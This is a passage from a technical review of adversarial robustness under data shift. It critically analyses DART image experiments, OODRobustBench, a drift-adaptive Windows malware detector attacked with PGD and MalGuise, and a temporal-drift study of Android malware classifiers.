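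DART itself is a form of domain adaptation, meaning that it uses some target data to make a source-trained model work on the target. It splits the network into a part g that turns an image into features and a part f that turns features into an answer. Its training objective follows from the theorem on attacked target data in the previous section:

$$\min_{g,f}\; L(f\circ g;\tilde Z_S) + \sup_{\tilde X_T}\left[\lambda_1\,\Omega(\tilde X_S,\tilde X_T,g) + \lambda_2\,L(f\circ g;(\tilde X_T,\hat Y_T))\right]$$

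The first term is the loss on labelled source images. The attacker alters the target images to make the bracketed expression as large as possible, while training adjusts the network to keep it small. Ω measures how much g's features differ between the source images and the attacked target images. In most of the experiments, Ω comes from a method called DANN, which trains a second network to predict an image's domain from its features and trains g to make those predictions fail.

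The last term is the loss on attacked target images. It needs labels, which the target images don't have, so DART uses an earlier model's predictions as pseudo-labels (Ŷ). The first pseudo-labels come from a network adapted to the target without any defence. Whenever the network in training becomes more accurate on the target, its predictions replace the current pseudo-labels. λ₁ and λ₂ are the weights of the two terms.

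The source images can be clean, altered to raise the loss as much as possible, or altered to move the network's prediction as far as possible from its prediction on the clean image (the "KL" version).

Wang and colleagues compared DART with several other methods under a 20-step PGD attack with a budget of 2/255. The undefended baseline is ordinary DANN. AT+UDA trains on attacked source images while aligning them with clean target images. Another method gives the target images pseudo-labels and runs adversarial training on them. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of images classified correctly under attack, then the percentage without an attack, then the share of correct answers that remain correct under attack. The second row gives results for source images, and the other rows give results for target images.

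| Training | Digits | OfficeHome | PACS | VisDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source only | 62.0 of 71.5 (87%) | 31.2 of 49.7 (63%) | 48.2 of 65.7 (73%) | 29.8 of 36.2 (82%) |
| Source only, tested on source | 90.4 of 96.7 (93%) | 47.1 of 68.9 (68%) | 64.6 of 82.9 (78%) | 47.8 of 60.7 (79%) |
| No defence | 53.9 of 69.9 (77%) | 1.5 of 57.4 (3%) | 11.0 of 81.1 (14%) | 0.6 of 73.0 (1%) |
| AT+UDA | 63.0 of 71.9 (88%) | 32.7 of 51.3 (64%) | 52.9 of 68.6 (77%) | 36.7 of 57.2 (64%) |
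| Pseudo-labelled target | 68.9 of 73.8 (93%) | 40.5 of 52.7 (77%) | 70.0 of 82.0 (85%) | 70.2 of 77.7 (90%) |
| DART, clean source | 74.5 of 78.3 (95%) | 40.7 of 56.4 (72%) | 73.3 of 85.5 (86%) | 71.7 of 78.4 (91%) |

The first two rows compare the same networks on both domains, so they are the most direct evidence of the shift's effect. On PACS, robust accuracy fell from 64.6% to 48.2%, a drop of 16.4 points. The networks also classified fewer clean images correctly after the shift, which would have lowered robust accuracy by 13.4 points even if the attack had changed the same share of correct answers as on source images. This loss of clean accuracy explains a little over four fifths of the drop in robust accuracy on PACS, OfficeHome and the digits, and all of it on VisDA.

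The networks mostly lost the ability to recognise the shifted images, even without an attack. When they did recognise one, an attack was only slightly more likely to succeed than on a source image. "Does not transfer well" is therefore too harsh a description of these results.

The comparison with target-trained networks is more mixed. On VisDA, source-only training is 40 points behind adversarial training on pseudo-labelled target images, and 37 of those points come from lower clean accuracy. On PACS, lower clean accuracy accounts for 14 of the 22 points. On OfficeHome and the digits, the two kinds of network are about equally accurate on clean images, and most of the gap (7 of 9 points and 5 of 7, respectively) comes from attacks succeeding more often against the source-only networks. Training on target images therefore makes a network harder to fool as well as more accurate.

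Source-only training also beats no defence on every dataset, by 8 points on the digits and by around 30 or more elsewhere. The digits are a weak test, since even an undefended network keeps 77% of its correct answers. A budget of 2/255 is tiny for mostly black-and-white images, and researchers usually allow 0.3 on handwritten digits, about 38 times as much.

### Why the source-only figures need care

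VisDA contains images of twelve kinds of object, with computer-generated images as one domain and real photographs as the other. Its 82% survival rate is an average over two very different directions. Networks trained on real photographs classified 53.5% of the computer-generated images correctly, and 41.6% under attack. Networks trained on computer-generated images classified only 19.0% of the photographs correctly, and 18.0% under attack. The second group kept 95% of its correct answers under attack, but a network that gives nearly the same answer to every picture would also be hard to attack and seldom right.

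AT+UDA shows more clearly what happens when such a network recovers its accuracy. In the same direction, from computer-generated images to photographs, it raised clean accuracy from 19.0% to 48.0%, but robust accuracy only from 18.0% to 24.1%. The network had trained on attacked source images and learned to recognise many more target images, yet attacks defeated about half of its correct answers. Here the robustness learned on the source failed to extend to the target. This was hard to see in the source-only figures because there were so few correct answers to attack.

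The source-only networks also used some target data. Wang and colleagues started every method from a network that DANN had already adapted to the target, and they chose each method's settings using a small set of labelled target images. A defender with no target data would probably do somewhat worse. The undefended baseline had the same advantages, and ordinary DANN also kept learning from target images throughout, so comparing the first and third rows of the table doesn't isolate the effect of adversarial training, whereas Alhamoud's experiment does.

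The individual pairs add to Alhamoud's finding about visual similarity by showing that accuracy under attack can depend heavily on which dataset is the source. Source-only networks trained on PACS photographs correctly classified 61.0% of sketches under attack, while those trained on sketches correctly classified 22.7% of photographs. The figure was 75.1% with house numbers from street photographs as the source and handwritten digits as the target, and 14.4% in the opposite direction. The Fréchet inception distance between two sets of images is the same in both directions, so it cannot predict such differences. The same is true of the domain divergence and the Wasserstein distance from the previous section.

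The difficult directions all go from a simple source to a complex target. Wang and colleagues ranked domains by the entropy of their pixel values, which is higher when an image uses many different shades. By this measure, photographs were the most complex domain in PACS and sketches the simplest, and house numbers were more complex than handwritten digits.

### What the target images contribute

DART had the highest robust accuracy on 33 of the 46 pairs under the PGD attack, but its lead over plain adversarial training on pseudo-labelled target images is modest. With clean source images, DART leads by 5.6 points on the digits, 3.3 on PACS, 1.5 on VisDA and 0.2 on OfficeHome. Most of the improvement over source-only training comes from attacking target images during training, which both methods do.

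When Wang and colleagues removed parts of DART's objective, the part that mattered more depended on the source and target datasets. With photographs as the source and sketches as the target, removing the loss on attacked target images lowered robust accuracy from 79.9% to 63.8%, while removing the domain-alignment term lowered it only to 76.3%. On one pair of digit datasets, removing the alignment term had the larger effect, lowering robust accuracy from 66.7% to 45.1%, compared with 53.6% without the loss on attacked target images.

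On VisDA, robust accuracy on the target ranged only from 70.9% to 71.7% across the three choices of source images. The choice mattered more on the source, where DART got 38.6% of images right under attack when trained with clean source images and 64.3% when trained with attacked ones. A defender who still expects to see old data would therefore have reason to train on attacked examples from both domains.

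Robustness also failed to carry over from target to source images. The networks trained on pseudo-labelled VisDA target images classified 70.2% of target images correctly under attack, but only 28.7% of source images. Low clean accuracy on the source images, just 37.7%, again accounts for much of this gap.

Later work has focused on better ways to use target data. *Toward Improving Robustness and Accuracy in Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Soni and Dutta, 2025) reports average robustness gains of 10.2% on PACS and 4.9% on VisDA over earlier methods. *TAROT* (Yang, 2025) claims better results on DomainNet, a harder set of domains, including on domains the network never saw in training. If that result holds up, adapting to one shift may give some protection against others.

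### A large loss that is easy to predict

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *OODRobustBench*, measured the loss on a much larger scale. They tested 706 robust networks on 23 shifts in the data. Eight of these shifts are alternative collections of images, such as photographs gathered later or artistic renderings of the same objects. The other fifteen are artificial corruptions, including noise, blur, fog and reduced contrast, each at five levels of severity. (They also tested changes in the attack, a separate question.)

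Robust accuracy fell by 18 points on average for networks trained on CIFAR-10 with a limit on the change to each pixel, and by 20 points for those trained with a limit on the straight-line distance. For networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, it fell by 27 points. On CIFAR-10, some shifts caused much larger drops than average, with robust accuracy falling by 30 points for fog, 32 for reduced contrast and 38 for the artistic renderings.

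Lower accuracy on unattacked images explains less of the drop in accuracy under attack here than in the DART experiments. The most robust CIFAR-10 network classified 93.2% of ordinary test images correctly, and 70.7% under attack. On the shifted images, these figures were 76.0% and 44.4%. The attack success rate, the share of correctly classified images that the attack caused the network to misclassify, rose from 24% to 42%, which accounts for about half of the 26-point drop in accuracy under attack. A larger attack budget may be part of the reason for the difference from DART, since these attacks could change each pixel by up to 8/255, four times as much as in the DART experiments.

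Yet a network's robustness on source data predicted its robustness on target data very well. For most shifts, a straight line fitted to the networks' source and target robustness had an R² above 0.9, meaning source robustness accounted for more than 90% of the variation in target robustness between networks.

A large drop in robustness and a strong correlation can occur together. The drop is the difference between one network's scores on two sets of images. The correlation is calculated across networks, so it stays strong if they all lose robustness in a regular way. Four CIFAR-10 networks from the benchmark are an example.

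| Network | Robust accuracy on source | Predicted on shifted data | Measured on shifted data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most robust | 70.7% | used to draw the line | 44.4% |
| HAT | 60.9% | 37.6% | 35.1% |
| TRADES | 52.6% | 31.8% | 31.6% |
| Least robust | 43.3% | used to draw the line | 25.3% |

The line through the first and last networks has a slope of 0.70, so each extra point of robustness on the source corresponds to about 0.7 points on the target. The line predicts the result for TRADES almost exactly, even though TRADES lost 21 points. Because the slope is below 1, the most robust networks lose the most points, but they are still the most robust on the target.

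HAT does worse than predicted because it fails badly on noisy images. Its robust accuracy dropped by 46 points under one kind of noise, compared with 9 points for the average network. A high correlation therefore doesn't guarantee that the prediction will hold for a particular network. Predictions also tend to be least reliable under the most damaging shifts, since several of these, including fog, reduced contrast and the artistic renderings, had weaker correlations than the rest.

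Li, Wang and colleagues extended their lines to a hypothetical network with perfect robustness on source data. Such a network would reach only 66% robustness on shifted CIFAR-10 images (71% with the straight-line limit) and 43% on shifted ImageNet images. These ceilings assume the trend continues well beyond any existing network, which nobody can check yet. For fog on ImageNet the slope is only about 0.1, so 10 more points of robustness on ordinary photographs would add about 1 point on foggy ones.

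On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy on source data had no evident correlation with robustness on target data, so it could not replace source robustness as a predictor. Two networks designed to handle corrupted images classified 80.3% and 83.5% of the shifted images correctly, but only 0.0% and 0.5% under attack. A network with ordinary adversarial training on source data classified only 64.6% of the shifted images correctly without an attack, but 30.2% under attack.

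These findings conflict less with Alhamoud's than the wording of the two papers suggests. Outside TerraIncognita, Alhamoud's networks lost between 12 and 19 points of robust accuracy, close to the 18-point average on CIFAR-10. Alhamoud and colleagues emphasise that these networks are much more robust than undefended ones, while Li, Wang and colleagues emphasise the large drop from robustness on the source data. Both groups find that networks with higher source robustness tend to have higher target robustness. This helps in choosing between networks for a given shift, but it helps less in predicting which shift will reduce robustness most. Visual similarity isn't enough to predict that either.

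### Shifted images can be harder to defend

Some of the fall may also reflect target data that are harder to defend, the effect that Ding and colleagues studied by retraining networks on altered images. One of their alterations pushes every pixel value x, between 0 and 1, towards black or white:

$$\hat x^{(p)} = \operatorname{sign}(2x-1)\,\frac{|2x-1|^{2/p}}{2} + \frac{1}{2}$$

At p = 2, the image is unchanged. At p = 4, a pixel value of 0.6 becomes 0.72, and as p grows without limit, every pixel except exact mid-grey approaches black or white. People can still see what the picture shows, so its label doesn't change. Networks with ordinary training reached similar clean accuracy on the different versions, but adversarially trained networks differed significantly in robust accuracy. Even gamma correction, a routine brightness adjustment, changed how robust a network could become on CIFAR-10.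 Ding and colleagues examined possible causes, including the distance between classes and the size of the network, but reached no definite answer.

This effect cannot explain the average losses in the DART experiments. Each domain is a source as often as it is a target, so the targets are on average no harder to defend than the sources. The effect could explain some of the differences between directions, because sketches may be easier to defend than photographs.

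OODRobustBench tests shifts in only one direction, from ordinary images to altered or unusual ones. Fog and reduced contrast both shrink the differences between pixels, so these images, like Zhang's altered digits, would be harder for any network to defend. Part of the 30-point loss under each of these two shifts probably reflects this extra difficulty and would remain even if robustness carried over perfectly.

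## What happened when a drift-adaptive malware detector was trained against attacks?

The closest malware counterpart to the image experiments is Li, Akil and Bertino's April 2026 study of Windows malware. They took a detector designed for monthly updates with a few newly labelled files, trained it against two kinds of attack, and then attacked it on the following month's malware. Adding attacked source files to the training made the detector much harder to fool with one attack. Doing the same with the other attack barely improved robustness and cut the detector's clean detection rate by more than half.

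All the defended detectors also trained on attacked target files, so the experiment doesn't show how well source robustness carries over on its own.

### How the detector adapts to drift

The detector, AdvDA, comes from an earlier paper, *Revisiting Concept Drift in Windows Malware Detection* (Li, Iyengar and colleagues, 2024). Its name is short for adversarial domain adaptation, where "adversarial" means that two networks train against each other, not that anyone attacks the detector.

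AdvDA is meant to stop a detector from relying on features that only the older malware has. For example, malware authors often pack their programs to hide the code, and disassembling a packed program can produce mostly directives that reserve storage space. A network trained on many such files may treat these directives as a sign of malware. It can then miss newer malware that contains fewer of them, and flag harmless programs that are also packed.

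AdvDA has three parts:

- a feature extractor g, which turns a file into a list of numbers;
- a label classifier f, which uses those numbers to predict whether the file is harmful;
- a domain discriminator d, which uses the same numbers to predict whether the file is from the source or the target.

The training objective also has three parts:

$$\min_{g,f}\; L(f\circ g(X_S);Y_S) + \lambda_1 L(f\circ g(X_T);Y_T) + \lambda_2\,\Omega(X_S,X_T,g)$$

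The first term is the classification loss on the labelled source files, and the second is the loss on the few labelled target files. The third measures how well the best discriminator can tell the domains apart:

$$\Omega(X_S,X_T,g) = \sup_d\left[-L(d\circ g(X_S);0) - L(d\circ g(X_T);1)\right]$$

Ω is zero when the discriminator always identifies the domain correctly, because both of its losses are then zero. Ω falls to about −1.39 when the two domains produce identical features, because the discriminator can then do no better than chance and its loss is ln 2 (about 0.69) on each domain. Training alternates between improving the discriminator and adjusting the other two parts, so g moves towards features that help to identify malware but contain little information about its age.

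The original AdvDA read a program's control-flow graph, a map of the order in which blocks of instructions can run. The 2026 version reads an image of the file's bytes. *LFreeDA* (Li and Bertino, 2025) describes the conversion, which turns each byte, a number from 0 to 255, into the grey level of one pixel and then shrinks the image to 56 × 56 pixels. At that size, a one-megabyte file has over 300 bytes for every pixel, so much of the detail disappears.

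In the original tests, AdvDA reached 88.6% accuracy on images and 96.6% on graphs, using 20 labelled target files from an older benchmark. The gap may be different in the 2026 study because it uses a larger image network.

### Replacing clean files with attacked ones

The robust version keeps the same objective but replaces the clean files X_S and X_T with altered ones. It adapts DART, the image defence, but doesn't need DART's pseudo-labels because some target files have real labels. Training starts from an AdvDA model that has already adapted to the target month.

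Li and colleagues used two attacks. PGD is a feature-space attack that uses full knowledge of the network and changes each pixel by at most 2/255 or 8/255. MalGuise is a problem-space attack that uses only the detector's score and changes the structure of the program itself while keeping it working.

Every defence trained on attacked target data, but the defences differed in their source data. For PGD, the researchers used DART's three options: clean, attacked to raise the loss, and the "KL" version. For MalGuise, they either attacked the source malware or left it clean.

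The two kinds of training also differ in when the attack runs. PGD computes new changes against the current network at every training step. MalGuise is too slow for that, so the researchers ran it once beforehand, against the undefended detector. In the final tests, both attacks ran against the defended detectors.

### Five monthly updates

The dataset, MB-24+, contains Windows malware from MalwareBazaar, a public feed of malware samples, and covers March to December 2024, except June. The March to May samples are the source data, and the researchers left out June to separate them from the later target data. For each month from July to November, they trained the detector on the source data plus 500 labelled files from that month, then tested it on the next month's malware. Each update kept the same source data but dropped the previous month's target files.

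Each month has between 81 and 126 malware families, and 27% to 50% of them were absent from the preceding month in the dataset. Some of these may not have been new to the detector, since a family absent in November may have been in the source data in March. But the detector was given only 500 files from each target month, including harmless ones. If the sample reflects the mix of files available, only about 115 to 145 of them are malware. Those months have 92 to 126 families each, so the detector received little more than one malware file per family on average, and probably none from many families.

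The shift affects accuracy on this dataset. Li and Bertino report that a detector adapted with unlabelled target files was up to 12.6% more accurate than one trained on the source alone.

Li and colleagues tested every detector at false-positive rates of 0.5%, 1% and 2%. They chose 500 labels because with fewer, the threshold needed for a low false-positive rate was close to the maximum score, so the detector flagged almost nothing. Even with 500, the undefended detector caught only 70.3% of the new malware on average without any attack.

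### What attacked source files added

The table shows averages over the five test months and the three false-positive rates. The PGD budget is 2/255 in both training and testing.

| Attack | Training | Attack success rate | Clean detection rate | Hours per update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | No defence | 100% | 70.3% | 0.24 |
| PGD | Clean source, attacked target | 28.6% | 68.4% | 0.71 |
| PGD | Attacked source and target | 3.2% | 66.6% | 0.90 |
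| PGD | Attacked source (KL) and target | 3.7% | 69.0% | 1.08 |
| MalGuise | No defence | 12.9% | 70.3% | 0.24 |
| MalGuise | Clean source, attacked target | 5.1% | 70.0% | 0.76 |
| MalGuise | Attacked source and target | 3.2% | 31.3% | 18.40 |

Using attacked source files instead of clean ones cut PGD's success rate from 28.6% to 3.2%. Clean detection fell by about two points, or not at all with the KL version. The benefit was largest at the strictest threshold. With clean source files, the attack succeeded 40% of the time at a false-positive rate of 0.5% and 18% of the time at 2%. With attacked source files, it succeeded only 2% to 5% of the time. A lower false-positive rate requires a higher threshold, so the attacker doesn't have to lower a file's score as far.

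The larger budget gave the same result. When both training and test used 8/255, training on attacked source files reduced the attack success rate from 79.5% to 12.1%. The standard deviations across months were 9.5 and 7.6 points, so variation between months is very unlikely to explain the difference. At this budget, both defences substantially lowered clean detection, to between 57% and 59%.

MalGuise fooled even the undefended detector only 12.9% of the time, so there was less room for improvement. Training on attacked target malware reduced this to 5.1% and left clean detection almost unchanged. Also training on attacked source malware reduced it to 3.2%, but clean detection fell to 31.3% and each update took 18.40 hours, 76.8 times as long as for the undefended detector. Running MalGuise on the source malware took 17.66 of those hours.

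The last defence is a poor choice even for an operator who expects every piece of malware to be attacked. It catches 31.3% of malware before an attack, and it can't catch more during one, because an attacker can always leave a file unchanged. The undefended detector would fall to 31.3% only if MalGuise succeeded on about 55% of the malware the detector normally catches, more than four times the measured rate.

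### Why clean detection might have collapsed

Li and colleagues think MalGuise's changes are so specific to each program that the attacked source malware resembles neither ordinary malware nor the target malware. If so, the network learns little about either by training on it.

Another explanation, which nobody has tested, is that the network learned to detect the attack. MalGuise alters only malware, so when it is applied to both the source and the target malware, every malware file in the training data carries traces of the attack and no harmless file does. A network that relied on those traces would catch altered malware and miss ordinary malware, which is what happened. If the source malware stays clean, the network has to recognise unaltered malware too, and clean detection stayed at 70% in that case. PGD training alters harmless files as well, so its traces don't separate malware from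 harmless files.

An easy way to check this would be to make the same structural changes to harmless programs and see whether the detector starts flagging them. If it did, adding altered harmless programs to the training data might restore much of the lost detection.

### The combination that is missing

Two choices for the source files and two for the target files give four ways to train. The table shows the attack success rates for PGD at 2/255, excluding the KL version.

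| | Clean target files | Attacked target files |
|---|---|---|
| **Clean source files** | 100% | 28.6% |
| **Attacked source files** | Not tested | 3.2% |

The missing combination, attacked source files with clean target files, matters most for robustness transfer. A detector trained this way would have learned its robustness from the source alone. It would still have used target data to adapt, so a stricter test would use none. AT+UDA uses the missing combination for images.

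Li and colleagues also attacked the detectors only on target months. Without matching results on source malware, we can't tell whether robustness fell after the shift, so the experiment doesn't test even the weak form of the claim. Their remark that source robustness may not transfer motivates the experiment, but the results neither confirm it nor rule it out.

The results do count against the strong form of the claim, that source robustness doesn't help at all on target data. The two defended detectors in the table differ only in whether their source files were attacked, and the one whose files were attacked did 25 points better on new malware. Something the network learned from attacks on old files helped it resist attacks on new ones.

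This result comes from only one setting, though, and the benefit may depend on the rest of the training. Attacked source files might help only a network that is also trained on some attacked target files. AdvDA also trains the network to make the two domains look alike to the classifier, which could help robustness carry over. The domain term in the objective probably had a small role, since its weight λ₂ was only 0.02. Going from perfectly distinguishable domains to identical ones would lower the objective by less than 0.03, whereas guessing the labels of the source files would add 0.69.

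MalGuise's attack success rate fell by 1.9 points when the source malware was attacked too, which is too small a drop to tell whether robustness from the source helped.

### Why images gave a different answer

In Wang and colleagues' image tests, DART's performance with clean source images and with attacked ones differed by less than two points on every dataset. For PGD on malware, the difference was 25 points.

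Li and colleagues suggest that robustness to PGD carries over between domains because PGD's changes, unlike MalGuise's, are not tied to particular inputs. That might help explain why the two attacks gave different results on malware, but it can't explain why the results for malware and images differed, because the image tests also used PGD.

One possible reason, though this is a conjecture, is that the malware detector had only 500 labeled target files, compared with about 9,000 source files. Attacks on so few files may cover only a small part of what the network will face, and attacks on the source files could cover some of the rest. The image networks had more target data, from about 1,000 training images in the smallest PACS domain to over 120,000 in the largest VisDA domain, and DART could attack all of these images by using pseudo-labels.

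The image results are weak evidence in the same direction, because they rest on a 1.9-point difference on one dataset. Attacked source images gave DART higher robust accuracy only on OfficeHome, at 42.6% compared with 40.7%. OfficeHome also has the fewest target images per class, with about 1,500 to 2,700 training images for 65 kinds of object.

The weights in the objective could also be responsible. In the malware study, the target loss counted half as much as the source loss, so with clean source files, two thirds of the classification weight went to accuracy on unaltered files and one third to robustness. Wang and colleagues searched for good weights on each dataset, while Li and colleagues reused the weights they had chosen for the undefended detector. A different weighting might have made the clean-source defence stronger.

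Repeating the malware experiment with more target labels, and choosing the weights separately for each defence, would help decide between these explanations. If the number of labels is the reason, the advantage of attacked source files should shrink as labels are added.

### Which malware the attacks were tried on

The attack success rates in this study are based on a small and unusual part of the malware. Normally, each detector's rate is calculated only over the files it catches before the attack, which can make a detector that misses borderline files look more robust than it is.

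Li and colleagues avoided this by attacking only the files that all nine of their detectors caught, which they call the common malware set. One detector was undefended, six were trained against PGD (three at each budget) and two were trained against MalGuise. They therefore tested every detector on the same files within a given month and false-positive rate.

This excludes most of the malware. Each set contains between 54 and 541 files, or about 4% to 45% of that month's malware. Across the five months, the sets contain 9% of the malware at a false-positive rate of 0.5% and 31% at a rate of 2%. The detector with the lowest detection rate, which was trained on MalGuise-attacked source malware, has the most influence on which files remain. It misses more than two thirds of all malware, which also limits the files available for the PGD comparison.

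The remaining files are the ones the detectors identify most confidently, and they probably have larger margins than the rest. Attack success rates over all detected malware are therefore likely higher than the published ones. It isn't clear how this affects the comparison between defences, because a defence that protects confidently detected files well might still do badly on borderline ones.

The small sets also make the MalGuise comparison less reliable. In the smallest set, with 54 files, a single file changes the result by 1.9 percentage points, which equals the average difference between clean and attacked source malware. The ranges within one standard deviation across months also overlap, at 5.1% ± 3.1 for clean source malware and 3.2% ± 2.7 for attacked. Even the undefended detector's range, 12.9% ± 8.8, overlaps with both.

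Although the averages overlap, there is some sign of a consistent difference within each month. The detector trained with attacked source malware had the lowest attack success rate in 12 of the 15 combinations of month and false-positive rate. However, the three false-positive rates within a month use the same trained detectors and many of the same files, so this is closer to five independent comparisons than to fifteen. This matters much less for the PGD results because the differences there are so large.

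### Byte images and unchanging harmless software

The study's clearest result comes from PGD, whose altered images need not match any working program. In machine code for Intel-compatible processors, for example, the hexadecimal byte 74 can tell the program to jump if two values are equal, and 75 to jump if they are not. Changing that byte by one, which is half of PGD's smaller budget, reverses the condition. Many different files shrink to nearly the same small image, which gives an attacker some freedom, but the attacker would still have to find a file that runs and does its harm.

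The 25-point gain against PGD is therefore evidence about robustness in feature space. Attacked source files added little protection against MalGuise, which produces working programs. Neither defence protected reliably against the other attack, so the gain against PGD does not show that the detector better resists real evasion.

Only the malware changed from month to month in the data, while a deployed detector would also face changes in harmless software. The 16,000 harmless files, which come from clean installations of Windows 8, 10 and 11 and from common applications, have no dates. The researchers assumed that harmless software stays the same over time and divided the files between the source and the target.

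This rules out the loss of robustness that can follow when newer harmless software forces an operator to raise the threshold. The strictest threshold, which the researchers set using harmless source files, may also be imprecise. If they split those files in the same proportion as the malware, they had 2,000 for setting thresholds, so the threshold for a 0.5% false-positive rate depends on the ten highest-scoring files.

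## Do detectors become easier to evade as their training data age?

Detectors become less accurate as their training data age, so more malware gets past them even if no one has altered it. The evidence is mixed on whether attacks also succeed more often on the malware that detectors still catch. A study of thirteen years of Android apps found no such increase in the typical case, but later work with a stronger attack did. The later work also attacked detectors adversarially trained only on old apps, and that training still seems to have stopped most attacks on newer malware.

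### Thirteen years of Android apps

The long study, *Adversarial Vulnerability Under Temporal Concept Drift*, uses KronoDroid, a dataset of Android apps from 2008 to 2020, which the researchers divided by the year of each app's last update. One part comes from real phones and has 36,755 harmless and 41,382 malicious apps. The other part comes from emulators, programs that imitate a phone, and has 35,246 harmless and 28,745 malicious apps.

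The researchers trained seven types of classifier: random forests, gradient boosting, nearest neighbours and four kinds of neural network. None had adversarial training. They tested each type in three ways:

- **Same-year:** train on some of a year's apps and test on the rest.
- **Cross-year:** train on one year and test on later years, with no updates.
- **Expanding-window:** train on all apps up to a given year and test on later years.

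The researchers built their attacks on a stand-in model, a logistic regression, which gives each feature a weight and adds up the results. They trained it on data from the same years as the classifiers, which the attacker never queries.

Their main attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single large step along the gradient, whereas PGD takes many small ones. The attack can switch a static feature on or off and change a dynamic feature (a system-call count) by at most one.

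### Measuring the drop

To compare models from different years, the researchers defined a metric called RobustDrop. If RA(t, u) is the robust accuracy of a model trained on year t and tested on year u, then

$$\text{RobustDrop}(t,u) = \text{RA}(t,t) - \text{RA}(t,u)$$

A model with 80% robust accuracy on apps from its own year and 65% on apps from five years later has a RobustDrop of 15 points.

RobustDrop tended to increase with the gap between training and test years. Spearman's rank correlation measures this tendency, and is 1 if every longer gap has a larger drop and 0 if there is no tendency either way. For static features, the correlation was 0.76 on emulators and 0.69 on phones. For dynamic features, it was 0.68 on emulators and 0.56 on phones.

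These correlations seem to rest on only thirteen data points, which would give the reported p-values of 0.003 to 0.046. The researchers probably used one typical RobustDrop for each gap from 0 to 12 years. RobustDrop is zero by definition when the gap is 0. The longest gaps come from the oldest training data, since only models trained on 2008 apps have a 12-year gap, and RobustDrop was largest for models trained on the earliest years. The correlations therefore can't separate the effect of the gap from anything peculiar to those years, such as a small number of apps.

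### How much of the drop comes from the attack

RobustDrop includes any loss of clean accuracy, and for dynamic features that loss accounts for nearly all of it. On emulators, the cross-year models classified 74.3% of later apps correctly before the attack and 72.8% after it. The attack lowered their accuracy by only 1.5 points, but RobustDrop averaged 18 points. At least 16.5 of those 18 points must come from lower clean accuracy, even if the attack did no damage to same-year apps. On phones, lower clean accuracy accounts for at least 16 of 16.9 points.

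The attack did much more damage with static features, reducing accuracy on later apps from 80.7% to 49.8% on emulators and from 86.1% to 59.6% on phones. The same attack also fooled the models on apps from their own year, so these drops alone don't show that the models had become easier to fool.

A better test is the attack success rate on later apps divided by the rate on same-year apps. For static features, the median ratio was 1.02 on emulators and 1.00 on phones, so the attack was typically about as likely to overturn a correct answer on later apps as on same-year apps.

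For models trained on the earliest years, however, attacks on static features did succeed more often as the test apps got newer, and robust accuracy fell faster than clean accuracy in several settings. The researchers suggest this may be because newer apps lie closer to the decision boundary, which is the margin argument again, but they did not measure this.

The abstract links a longer gap to "reduced adversarial robustness". That is correct if robustness means robust accuracy. The phrase could easily be read to mean that attacks generally work better against older models, which the medians don't support.

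### Retraining on all past data

According to the abstract, expanding-window retraining reduces but does not eliminate the loss of robustness. The table compares models trained on one year with models trained on all years so far, and gives RobustDrop in percentage points.

| Features | Trained on | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | RobustDrop | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static, emulator | One year | 80.7% | 49.8% | 10.5 | 22.2% |
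| Static, emulator | All years so far | 82.7% | 56.3% | 3.6 | 25.6% |
| Static, phone | One year | 86.1% | 59.6% | 9.6 | 18.2% |
| Static, phone | All years so far | 87.4% | 61.5% | 1.4 | 23.6% |
| Dynamic, emulator | One year | 74.3% | 72.8% | 18.0 | 0.3% |
| Dynamic, emulator | All years so far | 60.5% | 57.2% | 22.7 | 3.1% |
| Dynamic, phone | One year | 78.2% | 77.3% | 16.9 | 0.2% |
| Dynamic, phone | All years so far | 69.3% | 66.6% | 18.7 | 2.6% |

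The claim holds for static features but not dynamic ones. With dynamic features, retraining increased RobustDrop and lowered clean accuracy by 9 to 14 points. The researchers suggest that old samples can make a model adapt less well to recent apps.

According to the paper's discussion, retraining lowers attack success, but the reported attack success rate is higher after retraining in all four settings. The increase may occur because the attacker's stand-in model is also trained on the larger dataset, which could help the attacker find the classifiers' weaknesses.

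However, the attack success rates for static features don't match the accuracies next to them. If an attack overturns 22.2% of correct answers, accuracy should fall from 80.7% to no lower than about 63%. The reported figure is 49.8%, which would require overturning at least 38% of correct answers. Averaging over many tests can produce a small mismatch, but is unlikely to produce one of 16 points. The columns may summarise the tests differently, for example one by the mean and another by the median.

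If we calculate attack success from the accuracies instead, retraining lowers it for static features, from 38% to 32% on emulators and from 31% to 30% on phones. For dynamic features it still rises, from 2% to 5% on emulators and from 1% to 4% on phones. So it is unclear whether retraining made the static models easier or harder to fool, but it clearly didn't make the dynamic ones harder to fool.

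RobustDrop also falls when a model becomes less robust on same-year apps, so a smaller drop doesn't always mean a better model. This happened when the researchers trained only on the latest three years. For static features on phones, RobustDrop was 6.8 points, compared with 9.6 for single-year training. But robust accuracy on later apps was also lower, at 53.0% compared with 59.6%, so an operator would prefer the single-year model despite its larger drop.

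A further control trained models on apps from all past years but kept the training set about the size of a single year's. With static features on phones, these models had a robust accuracy of 64.2%, compared with 59.6% for single-year models and 61.5% for models trained on the full history. The full history had nearly seven times as many apps, but the extra apps added nothing, so all the gain in that setting came from the range of years.

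However, the small training sets should match the single-year ones in size, but on emulators the small sets averaged 3,668 apps and the single-year sets averaged 2,220. The averages therefore probably cover different mixes of years, which could explain some of the differences between training methods.

### What the attack could and couldn't do

The researchers also tried SPSA, an attack that estimates the gradient by making random changes and observing how the stand-in's loss responds. It almost never worked, but this doesn't show that the detectors are robust. After each attack, the researchers rounded the features to valid values, since an app can't request 0.3 of a permission or make 12.4 system calls. For static features, the rounding removed every change SPSA had made, so the researchers base their conclusions mainly on FGSM.

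FGSM's changes survived rounding but were small. On average, it altered between four and five static features and about the same number of system-call counts, each count by one. Many apps make thousands of system calls, so it isn't surprising that the attack on dynamic features succeeded only 0.2% to 0.3% of the time. This low rate may be due more to the small size of the allowed changes than to the detectors' robustness.

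Both attacks are feature-space attacks. The researchers built no altered apps, so their results can't be read as evasion rates for real malware.

Because of the stand-in, the attack also uses old knowledge on new apps, so drift may weaken the attack as well as the detector. An attacker who could query the detector would not have this handicap. Vulnerability might therefore have increased even though the median ratio is 1, and a stronger attack would reveal the increase.

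The study also cannot show whether a defence loses its effect, because none of its models had one. It examined how ordinary detectors age and mostly found that they lose accuracy.

### When an alteration helps the defender

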